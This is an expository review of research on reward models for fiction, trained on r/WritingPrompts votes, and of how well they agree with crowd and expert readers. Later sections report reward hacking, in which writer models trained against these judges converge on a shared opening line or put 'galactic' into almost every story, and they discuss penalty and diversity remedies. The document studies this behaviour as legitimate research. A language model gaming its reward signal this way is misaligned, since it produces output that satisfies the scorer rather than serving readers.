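
Chen and colleagues compared StoryER's vote labels with the opinions of new readers, using 200 high-voted and 200 low-voted r/WritingPrompts stories. Eight crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rated each story from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The workers compared stories before rating them and gave brief reasons. To catch careless work, the researchers checked how long workers took, included an extremely poor story and showed some workers the same story twice.

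Chen and colleagues then kept the 100 high-voted and 100 low-voted stories whose eight ratings varied least. Because the high-voted stories had higher ratings, the researchers concluded that upvotes reflect what people prefer, but they don't report how much higher the ratings were.

This evidence supports the votes only in easy cases, where a popular story is paired with an unpopular one and readers mostly agree. Readers' ratings would probably match the votes much less often on the LitBench pairs with the closest vote counts.

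StoryER's model had a rank correlation of 0.583 with these readers. Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.422. Ignoring ties, this means that the model and the readers put (1 + 0.422)/2, or 71%, of the pairs of stories in the same order.

A much cruder model could have done as well. Suppose the readers rated every high-voted story above every low-voted one, and a model could recognize the two groups but ordered the stories within each group at random. Among 200 stories, 10,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs contain one story from each group. The model would get all of those right and half of the rest, or 75% overall. The readers' ratings of the two groups surely overlapped, but a model could still reach a correlation of 0.583 without any skill at choosing between two popular stories.

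### A vote-trained model on expert-labeled pairs

Chen and colleagues' crowd workers were not literary experts. Fein and colleagues report a direct test against expert labels in an appendix to LitBench. They ran their best vote-trained model on the Writing Quality Benchmark, a collection of 4,729 pairs that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) assembled from five datasets for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. Four of the datasets have expert labels:

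- Synthetic Mirror pairs human-written passages with AI-written ones.
- Art or Artifice has stories of 1,500 to 3,000 words, with at least one AI-written story in each pair.
- LAMP-test comes from AI-written paragraphs that professional writers edited.
- Style Mimic pairs an excerpt by an award-winning author with an imitation by a student in a graduate writing program.

The fifth, LM Arena, has crowd judgments of AI-written responses. The table compares the LitBench model with two older OpenAI models used as off-the-shelf judges and with a model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on experts' edits.

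| Dataset | Pairs | LitBench model | Trained on expert edits | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | 47.2% | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP-test | 1,210 | 47.8% | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | 301 | 66.8% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena (crowd) | 1,959 | 53.8% | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

Across the four expert sets, the LitBench model agreed with 1,410 of 2,777 labels (50.8%), no better than guessing. Fein and colleagues respond that the benchmark mostly covers AI-written text and edited drafts, whereas LitBench compares whole stories written by people. This defense is reasonable for three of the four sets.

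Synthetic Mirror mostly tests whether a model can recognize AI writing and mark it down. Pangram's AI detector scored 100% on it, but did little better than chance on pairs that didn't compare AI writing with human writing. LitBench's training stories nearly all predate ChatGPT, so the model trained on them had little or no AI writing to learn from. It scored 50.2%, showing almost no preference between AI and human passages, while GPT-4o scored 7.5%, choosing the AI passage more than nine times in ten.

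The Art or Artifice stories are longer than nearly anything in LitBench, and with only 144 pairs, random guessing could score anywhere from 42% to 58%. In LAMP, the experts made about eight edits per passage, and votes on two completely different stories provide little training data for detecting edits such as the removal of a cliché.

Style Mimic is the fairest of the four tests, because people wrote both texts. The LitBench model scored 66.8% on it, about the same as the model trained on expert edits and within two points of the highest score Chakrabarty and colleagues report for any model. So a model trained on votes may well learn to reward something that experts also value.

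The evidence for this is weak. The 301 Style Mimic pairs come from only 50 writing instructions, so they aren't independent. On 50 independent pairs, guessing would usually score between 36% and 64%, and the score of 66.8% is only just above that range. The LitBench model is also built on a language model that may have been trained on the award-winning authors' books. If the labels usually favor those authors, as seems likely, a preference for familiar text would raise its score. Testing the same language model without the vote training would show how much the votes contributed.

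Conversely, the model trained on expert edits scored only 51.0% on LM Arena's crowd labels. No model in the study reached 60% on that set, so the low score may not mean that experts and crowds want different things. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgments may simply be noisier.

### Expert tests without a vote-trained model

Two other benchmarks have suitable labels, but neither study tested a model trained on story votes.

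In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters labeled 500 pairs of story continuations. They read the background to each story, chose between two continuations that differed in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence, and explained their choices. The paper's generative reward model matched the screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 54.1%, within the range expected from guessing on 500 pairs. Its training labels came largely from other language models, so its low score isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry models trained on votes.

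Screenwriters' choices are evidently hard to predict. For training data, the researchers showed Gemini more than 4,000 other screenwriter-labeled pairs, each in both orders. It agreed with the screenwriters both times on about 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third. Choosing at random would agree both times on a quarter.

*Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts. After eight hours of training, eleven annotators experienced in evaluating creative content scored the texts from 0 to 3. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and avoided pairing texts of very different lengths, so that the pairs would differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. Standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs.

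The study contrasts the standard models' 52.7% with 81.8% for generative reward models that reason first, but 81.8% is one model's score on English. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages, and the weakest result was 50.3%. The 52.7% is also a little uncertain, because two of the four standard models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

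Reasoning models did best in both studies, but reasoning lowered accuracy at predicting votes in LitBench's tests. This may be because trained judges apply criteria that a model can state and check, while votes depend more on qualities that are hard to put into words. That explanation is only a guess, since the models also differed in their training data.

Language models ranked most of the stories in Xia and colleagues' StoryRMB, and people then checked the rankings, so it isn't a test of agreement with experts. However, Xia and colleagues did use it to test the model trained on expert edits. Each question offers four stories, so guessing scores 25%, and that model scored 24.0%. Vote-trained models are thus not the only ones that do badly when the texts and judges change.

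### How far experts agree with each other

No model can agree with every expert if the experts disagree with each other. Fein and colleagues cite Teresa Amabile's 1982 paper on the consensual assessment technique as evidence that expert readers agree strongly when they rank creative prose and poetry. *Rewarding Creativity*, however, describes low agreement between annotators as a standard problem with human evaluation of creative writing.

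Part of the explanation may be that a panel is more consistent than its members. If any two experts' ratings correlate at only 0.3, the average ratings of two separate panels of ten would correlate at

$$\frac{10 \times 0.3}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} = 0.81$$

A study could therefore report high agreement for the panel even though individual experts often disagreed.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are asked. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired professional writers to edit AI-written paragraphs. They found that the writers agreed on the text's undesirable habits, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition, which the researchers sorted into seven categories. Experts who would cut the same phrases might still disagree about which of two polished stories is better.

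A later experiment in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* shows this difference between clear and close cases. Nine professional writers ranked sets of three AI-written texts, with three writers judging each set. The researchers compared these rankings with their model's scores, which run from 1 to 10. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when two texts were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when the gap was more than three points. The majority preference of the three writers matched the model's scores more often than individual preferences did.

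These differences affect how to read a benchmark score. Suppose each expert has an independent 80% chance of picking the story that most experts would prefer. Two experts will then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. A model that always picked the story most experts would prefer would match one expert on 80% of pairs and the majority of three on about 90%. Under these assumptions, a model that matched a single screenwriter on 68% of pairs would do as well as a second screenwriter. If screenwriters agree on 85% of pairs, the same model would do worse than a second screenwriter.

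Filtering for agreement doesn't always solve the problem. WritingPreferenceBench kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Without ties, at least two of three annotators will always agree, so this rule mainly removed pairs with tied scores. The benchmark also required a gap of at least one point between the texts' scores, which probably did more to exclude close cases.

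### Where expert and popular taste differ

In the experiment from *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, experts strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, while lay judges had no clear preference. Careless reading might explain some differences of this kind. Surge AI, which runs a writing leaderboard judged by professional writers on its own platform, says that casual users miss continuity errors and reward prose that looks impressive. In one of its examples, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The company benefits if expert judges seem necessary, but researchers could test its claim by checking whether stories with continuity errors do worse with experts than in forum votes.

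Experts and voters may still share many dislikes. The professional writers objected to unnecessary exposition, and losing stories in LitBench also featured long explanations of their worlds. Experts and voters are more likely to disagree about jokes and twist endings. Forum readers often reward them, while an editor might find a story slight if everything in it sets up the last line.

### Estimating a model's agreement with experts

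If researchers knew how often votes match expert judgments, they could make a rough estimate for a vote-trained model. Let $v$ be the share of pairs in which the votes and the experts prefer the same story, and let $m$ be the share in which the model picks the higher-voted story. With only two choices, the model also agrees with the experts when both of them go against the votes. If the model's departures from the votes are unrelated to the experts' departures, then

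$$\text{model–expert agreement} = mv + (1-m)(1-v)$$

With $m$ at 78% and $v$ at 65%, this gives 0.507 + 0.077, or 58%. The table shows the results for other values of $v$, all of which are assumed, not measured. The last column gives the full range possible without assuming independence.

| Votes match experts | Model matches experts, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 28% to 72% |
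| 65% | 58% | 43% to 87% |
| 80% | 67% | 58% to 98% |
| 90% | 72% | 68% to 88% |

If independence holds and the votes agree with the experts more often than chance, the model always agrees with the experts less often than the votes do. The wide ranges show how much the model's agreement with the experts depends on assuming independence.

Averaging could make the model better than the independent estimate. If 100 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of choosing the experts' favorite, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time. Training also averages over tens of thousands of pairs, which helps cancel out chance effects on the votes that can't be detected from the text.

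In the best case, votes would match experts on 80% of pairs and differ on the other 20% purely at random. A model that matched 78% of the votes would then match the experts on about 97% of pairs, by the same calculation that the previous section used for noisy labels. The same two figures, 78% and 80%, are therefore compatible with both 67% and 97% agreement with experts, depending on why the votes and the experts differ.

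When voters share a bias, collecting more votes can make the labels less like the experts' choices. Suppose the forum likes jokes more than experts do, and each voter has a 45% chance of choosing the experts' favorite in pairs where the other story is funnier. The majority of 100 voters will choose it only 16% of the time. Because jokes are visible in the text, a model trained on these labels would learn the forum's preference.

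If votes matched experts on only 65% of pairs, bias would have to be part of the reason. If voters always leaned toward the experts' choice and chance alone reversed the result in 35% of pairs, a model that predicted every expert choice correctly would match only 65% of the votes. LitBench's models match 78%, so they would need to have learned some of the ways in which votes predictably differ from expert judgment, unless the expert labels were too noisy to trust. If votes matched experts on 80% of pairs, the models' accuracy wouldn't require such bias.

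### Asking experts about the disagreements

Researchers could measure all of this with LitBench's own test pairs. When the model and the votes favor the same story, an expert must agree with both or neither. Only the pairs on which they differ can show which is closer to expert judgment. That is about 22% of the 2,480 pairs, or 546. If experts side with the model in a share $s$ of these, the model's agreement with experts exceeds that of the votes by

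$$0.22 \times (2s - 1)$$

If experts agreed with the model in 60% of the disputed pairs, the model's overall rate of agreement with experts would be 4.4 percentage points higher than that of the votes. At 40%, it would be 4.4 points lower. If experts judged all 546 disputed pairs, the estimate of this difference would have a margin of error of about two points.

Three professional writers or editors should judge each disputed pair, along with a random sample of 500 pairs on which the model and the votes agree. The sample is needed to estimate how often experts agree with the votes overall. The experts would read both stories in full and in random order, without seeing scores, usernames, posting times or authors' notes. Their judgments would also show how often the experts agree with each other.

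Three judgments on each of 1,046 pairs would be affordable, costing about $31,000 at $10 per judgment. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers a similar rate, $100 to rank ten sets of three short texts.

The study should also give the same pairs to ordinary readers who don't use the forum. If these readers read both stories in full and agreed with the experts rather than the votes, the problem would probably be exposure or careless voting, which better filters might reduce. If they agreed with the votes, experts and the public would want different things from a story, and a developer would have to choose which group's taste to train on.

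## Scoring and optimizing machine-written stories

Developers mostly want to judge stories written by language models, but models trained on votes learn almost entirely from human stories. Machine-written stories have different faults. Human writers seldom bring a dead character back without explanation, so votes on their stories provide little evidence of how readers react to such mistakes, which the small language models of 2022 often made. Current models write more consistent prose, but it is full of the clichés and needless exposition that professional writers cut when Chakrabarty and colleagues hired them as editors.

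### StoryER on generated stories

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of StoryER on machine-written stories in 2022. They took 100 stories from a small language model trained on high-voted r/WritingPrompts stories and 100 from another copy trained on low-voted ones. They chose stories without severe coherence problems and asked paid readers to rate how much they enjoyed them. StoryER's scores had a rank correlation of 0.343 with these ratings, compared with 0.583 for human-written stories. Ignoring ties, StoryER and the readers put about 62% of pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 71% for human-written stories.

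Some of the drop may come from the stories themselves, because stories of similar quality are harder to rank. Two copies of one small model probably wrote stories closer in quality than those in the human set, which mixed popular stories with unpopular ones. None of the study's five other measures did better than 0.164.

StoryER's model did worse on generated stories that people had rated for coherence, with a correlation of only 0.194 between its scores and their ratings. Typical faults in these stories were repeated plots and contradictory events. The model also gave two types of deliberately broken stories average scores of 0.24 and 0.32, close to the 0.35 it gave low-voted human stories.

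Chen and colleagues then trained a second version with broken stories added to the training data. At each training step, it learned to score a high-voted story above a low-voted one, and a low-voted story above a broken one.

| Test | Votes only | Votes and broken stories |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out vote accuracy | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| Correlation with ratings of human stories | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| Correlation with enjoyment of generated stories | 0.343 | 0.266 |
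| Correlation with coherence of generated stories | 0.194 | 0.747 |

The second version was much better at detecting incoherence and somewhat worse at everything else. It may have partly learned to recognize machine writing. When Chen and colleagues scored four groups of generated stories, the original model's averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.57, while the second version's were all about 0.3, far below its 0.66 for low-voted human stories. The second version could filter out broken drafts, but it would be less useful for choosing the best of the others.

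### LitBench's crowd study

Fein and colleagues tested their best Bradley-Terry reward model on newer machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The researchers then paid 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain $12 an hour to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people judged each pair, and they chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

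The earlier preprint by Fein and colleagues gives 57% for the favorite and 41% for the other story. It doesn't explain the remaining 2%, and excluding it would raise the favorite's share to about 58%, so the two versions don't fully agree. The preprint also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge on LitBench, performed at chance in this study.

One pair per prompt makes 40 pairs and between 400 and 520 judgments, or about ten per worker. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, for a range of 52% to 61%. But a dozen people judging the same two stories provide much less information than a dozen people judging different pairs. If readers' true support for the model's favorite varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the range would widen to about 49% to 64%. The result is only moderate evidence that the model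 does better than chance.

Even taken at face value, 56.4% is low for this comparison, because the best and worst of 64 drafts should be the easiest pair to get right. If the model's scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 64 are about 4.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose a reader's liking for the stories is also normally distributed and has a correlation of $\rho$ with the model's scores. The chance that the reader prefers the model's favorite is then about

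$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{4.7\rho}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A result of 56.4% implies a correlation of only about 0.05. For two drafts chosen at random, the same model would agree with a reader just under 52% of the time. At the top of the wider range, 64%, the correlation would be about 0.11 and agreement on random drafts about 53%.

This calculation measures agreement with individual readers, who may not agree much with each other. If each reader had a 56.4% chance of choosing the model's favorite in every pair, a majority of 11 readers would choose it in about two-thirds of the 40 pairs. But the same average could come from 20 pairs with an 80% chance and 20 with a 33% chance, and the model would then be clearly right about half the prompts and clearly wrong about the rest. Results for each pair would distinguish these cases and show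 whether the model simply favored one of the two GPT models.

The preprint concludes that training on Reddit votes generalizes to new machine-written stories, but with substantial room for improvement. Its results support at most a weak version of that claim. A developer who used this model to pick one of 64 drafts would have to generate all of them, and the chosen story would probably be only slightly better than a random draft.

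### StoryReward's results

StoryReward, the model by Xia and colleagues, performs much better on machine-written stories. Their test, StoryRMB, has 1,133 questions, each with a premise and four stories, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before training on story pairs | After |
|---|---|---|
| StoryReward, built on Qwen3-8B | 53.5% | 75.0% |
| StoryReward, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 61.4% |
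| GPT-4o | 66.3% | – |

Xia and colleagues say both versions achieved the best results, but GPT-4o beat the Llama version. Training improved both versions by a large margin.

The 75.0% mostly measures agreement with other language models, which ranked most of the stories before people checked the rankings. Human annotators ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. Language models also labeled about half of StoryReward's training pairs, so the training and test labels have a similar origin.

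In some questions, the correct answer is a human-written story and the other three stories are machine-written. Existing reward models did significantly worse on these questions, which Xia and colleagues see as a preference for machine prose. StoryReward did better, but it could have learned to recognize human writing from its many training pairs of human originals and machine rewrites. That ability wouldn't help much in choosing between drafts by the same language model.

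A best-of-16 test avoids this problem and uses human rankings. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Each reward model then picked one story, and the model whose pick ranked higher won. StoryReward lost fewer than 30% of its comparisons with other reward models. Two models choosing at random would each lose about 47% of the time and tie the rest, so StoryReward's advantage is clear even with only about 100 premises.

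The test compares StoryReward only with other reward models, several of which scored below chance on StoryRMB. The average human rank of StoryReward's picks would be more informative. A model choosing at random would average 8.5 out of 16.

These results are better evidence for story-specific training than for votes, since only about 6% of StoryReward's training pairs came from reader engagement.

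### From selecting drafts to training a writer

Picking the best of 64 drafts can only produce a story the language model could already write, whereas training the model on a judge's verdicts changes what it writes.

Raychev and colleagues trained their writers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates a language model from pairs of texts without giving each text a separate score. Let $\pi(c)$ be the probability that the writer gives to the chosen story and $\pi(r)$ the probability it gives to the rejected one, with $\pi_0$ for the same probabilities before training. The loss is

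$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(r)}{\pi_0(r)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with changes in probability instead of scores. It falls as the chosen story becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Smaller values of the setting $\beta$ allow the writer to move further from its starting point.

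The experiment passed information from the votes to the writers in several steps:

1. Raychev and colleagues used their 32B vote-trained judge as the learned reference judge, the yardstick in place of human readers.
2. The reference judge relabeled about 21,800 other pairs of human stories.
3. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Some answered directly, while others reasoned first.
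4. A writer model produced two stories for each of 192 prompts. A small judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which its two verdicts canceled out.
5. DPO updated the writer on the remaining pairs, and the process repeated with new stories for about 460 steps.
6. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of the writer's stories. The reference judge compared stories from different writers and stages of training, and the results gave each saved version an Elo rating.

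Elo ratings come from chess. A lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 400 means about a 91% chance.

### More accurate judges, lower-rated writers

The reasoning judges matched more of the reference judge's labels on human stories, but the reference judge usually gave higher ratings to writers trained with the direct-answer judges. The table compares the highest rating each writer reached. A positive lead means the writer trained with the direct-answer judge was rated higher.

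| Writer size | Judge size | Lead for direct answers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct answers won in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. With that lead, the reference judge would choose the direct-answer story about 67% of the time. Each line of results comes from a single training run, so the ranges don't cover the variation between runs.

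The same pattern appeared within the training of one reasoning judge. The judge matched 79.2% of the reference labels after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the writing model trained with the 250-step version was rated higher. A developer who chose between the two versions by their accuracy on human stories would have chosen the worse one for training a writing model.

Over-optimization is especially clear in one run, in which a 4B writer was trained with a 4B reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer gained 163 points on that judge's ratings but lost 301 on the reference judge's. The small judge would have preferred the later stories about 72% of the time, while the reference judge would have preferred the earlier ones about 85% of the time.

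Such weaknesses may appear sooner with larger writers. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B writer's rating peaked around step 130, the 4B writer's around step 320, and the two smallest writers' near the end of training. Larger direct-answer judges kept improving the 4B writer's rating, even when the judge was more than three times the writer's size.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that the reasoning judges' training may explain their results. That training rewarded correct verdicts but not correct reasoning, so a judge could learn arguments that worked on human stories but failed on the writer's new ones. They didn't test this explanation.

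The direct-answer judges may also have had an unfair advantage, because the reference judge answers directly too and belongs to the same Qwen3 family. If it makes the same mistakes as the small direct-answer judges, a writer could exploit those mistakes without losing rating. The run with $\beta = 0.002$, the smallest value tested, reached the highest rating of its group, 1,122 points compared with 357 for $\beta = 0.1$. Moving further from the starting point may have improved the stories, or it may have led the writer to exploit more of the mistakes that both judges make.

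Li and colleagues argue in *Rewarding Creativity* that judges that explain their verdicts provide richer guidance for reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues' results don't refute this, because their writing models received only the verdicts, not the explanations. A system that also used the explanations to revise stories might get different results.

### A second judge and a shared opening line

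To check the reference judge, Raychev and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 model with no training on story votes. It compared 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from a direct-answer writer and one from a reasoning writer. All the stories were versions that the reference judge had rated highest. The larger model preferred the direct-answer story in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a range of 42% to 63%).

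The researchers call this inconclusive, but the two judges' results differ more than that suggests. The 80 comparisons came from two settings, 40 from each. The reference judge's ratings put direct answers ahead by 135 points in one setting and 269 in the other, which implies about 60 wins out of 80. The second judge may have been wrong, and choosing each writer's peak probably exaggerates the leads, but the advantage of direct answers seems to depend heavily on the judge. No human readers compared the stories.

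When the 4B writer with a 4B direct-answer judge reached its highest rating, 94% of its stories had the same opening line, a problem that can be found without literary judgment. Forum readers would notice the repetition quickly, but the judge couldn't detect it because it compared only two stories for one prompt at a time. An opening line that wins one comparison can win all of them, and nothing in the training discourages the writer from reusing it.

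### Almost every story becomes galactic

In a second experiment, from October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used LitBench's own reward model to train a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on 12,414 LitBench prompts (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). At each of 200 steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scored the stories.

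Training then compared each story's score with the average for its group. If $r_i$ is the score of story $i$ and there are $G$ stories in the group, the story's advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

Training makes stories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of 16 otherwise equal stories are set in space, and the reward model gives them one extra point each. Their advantage is 0.875, and the other 14 get −0.125, so the writing model learns to set more stories in space. Once all 16 are set in space, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't move the model back toward other settings.

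By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The votes may have given the reward model a slight bias toward science fiction, which would do little harm when ranking human replies to the same prompt. Repeated patterns also appeared in the writing model's reasoning, including references to r/WritingPrompts, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

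Baldo and colleagues measured quality independently of the reward model with EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark in which a language model grades stories. The reward model's score kept rising during training, but the benchmark score peaked and then fell.

They also tested a remedy called Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model looks at 32 recent stories, along with their scores, and searches for suspicious patterns in the ones that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every new story against the list, and the story loses half a point for each penalty that applies:

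$$\text{training reward} = \text{reward-model score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties}$$

The list drops a penalty when none of the sampled stories triggers it.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The run with penalties scored higher on the benchmark but lower on the reward model. If two stories for the same prompt had these average reward-model scores, LitBench's model would give the one from the run without penalties a 78% chance of being preferred.

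Even with penalties, the benchmark score still fell by 1.6 points from its peak. A half-point penalty may also be too small for some patterns. If a space setting adds one point, a single penalty removes only half of the incentive. A larger penalty would remove all of it, but could also keep the writer from using a space setting where the prompt calls for one.

Language models proposed the penalties, applied them and graded the final stories, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences that language models share. The word "galactic" spread to almost every story, which is stronger evidence of a failure than the benchmark scores because anyone can count the stories that contain it.

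Developers can also warn a judge about biases they expect. *Right in the Right Way* instructed its Gemini judge not to prefer a story merely for being shorter, and to consider fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance. Such instructions help with familiar problems like length, but few developers would have anticipated a bias involving galaxies.

### Loss of variety

Sameness has causes other than votes. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how a language model's fiction changes across stages of training, cites earlier research in which training on human feedback made models' outputs less varied. It also cites a comparison in which models without this training did better at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. A model trained on one forum's votes could repeat that forum's favorite themes in addition to having this general tendency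 toward sameness.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found the same trade-off with a general-purpose reward model. Training on its preferences raised the rewards of stories but significantly reduced their variety. DivPO, the paper's alternative, chooses training pairs based on both reward and how unusual each text is. In one setting, its outputs were 74.6% more varied than those of ordinary DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality. The study measured variety using only the first five words, so it could miss stories that open differently but share a plot.

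*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of stylistic variety in machine-written fiction. Raychev and colleagues cite it for the finding that optimizing a model to win preference comparisons can reduce that variety. In their own experiments, the writer models converged on a style with both kinds of judge, but they produced more duplicate lines with direct-answer judges in the shared-opening setting.

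Before reinforcement learning, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* trains the language model further on creative texts selected for their range of styles and narratives. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already write, so a wider starting range gives it more varied stories to reinforce. But if the reward still favors one theme, the model could end up just as repetitive despite the extra training.

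All of these remedies reward variety or add it to the data, because a score for a single story can't measure it. Suppose a writer answers 100 prompts with excellent stories that all open the same way. A judge that reads them one at a time could reasonably give every story a high score, but someone who read the whole collection would probably be unhappy with the repetition.

### Testing optimized writers with readers

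A convincing test of vote-based training would ask people to compare stories from before training, from the stopping point selected by the reward model, and from the end of the run. Using more prompts would help more than adding readers for each prompt, since having too few prompts was the main weakness of LitBench's crowd study. With one comparison for each of 400 prompts, the margin of error would be about five points. That would be enough to detect a moderate improvement, but not to detect with much confidence one as small as the crowd study's 6.4 points above chance.

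Readers should also judge stories in batches. One group could compare single stories while another reads ten stories from each writer, each for a different prompt, and chooses which writer they would rather keep reading. If the trained writer won the single comparisons but lost the batch comparisons, its individual stories would have improved at the expense of variety. Researchers could then test whether penalties or more varied training data helped it win the batch comparisons while still winning the single ones.
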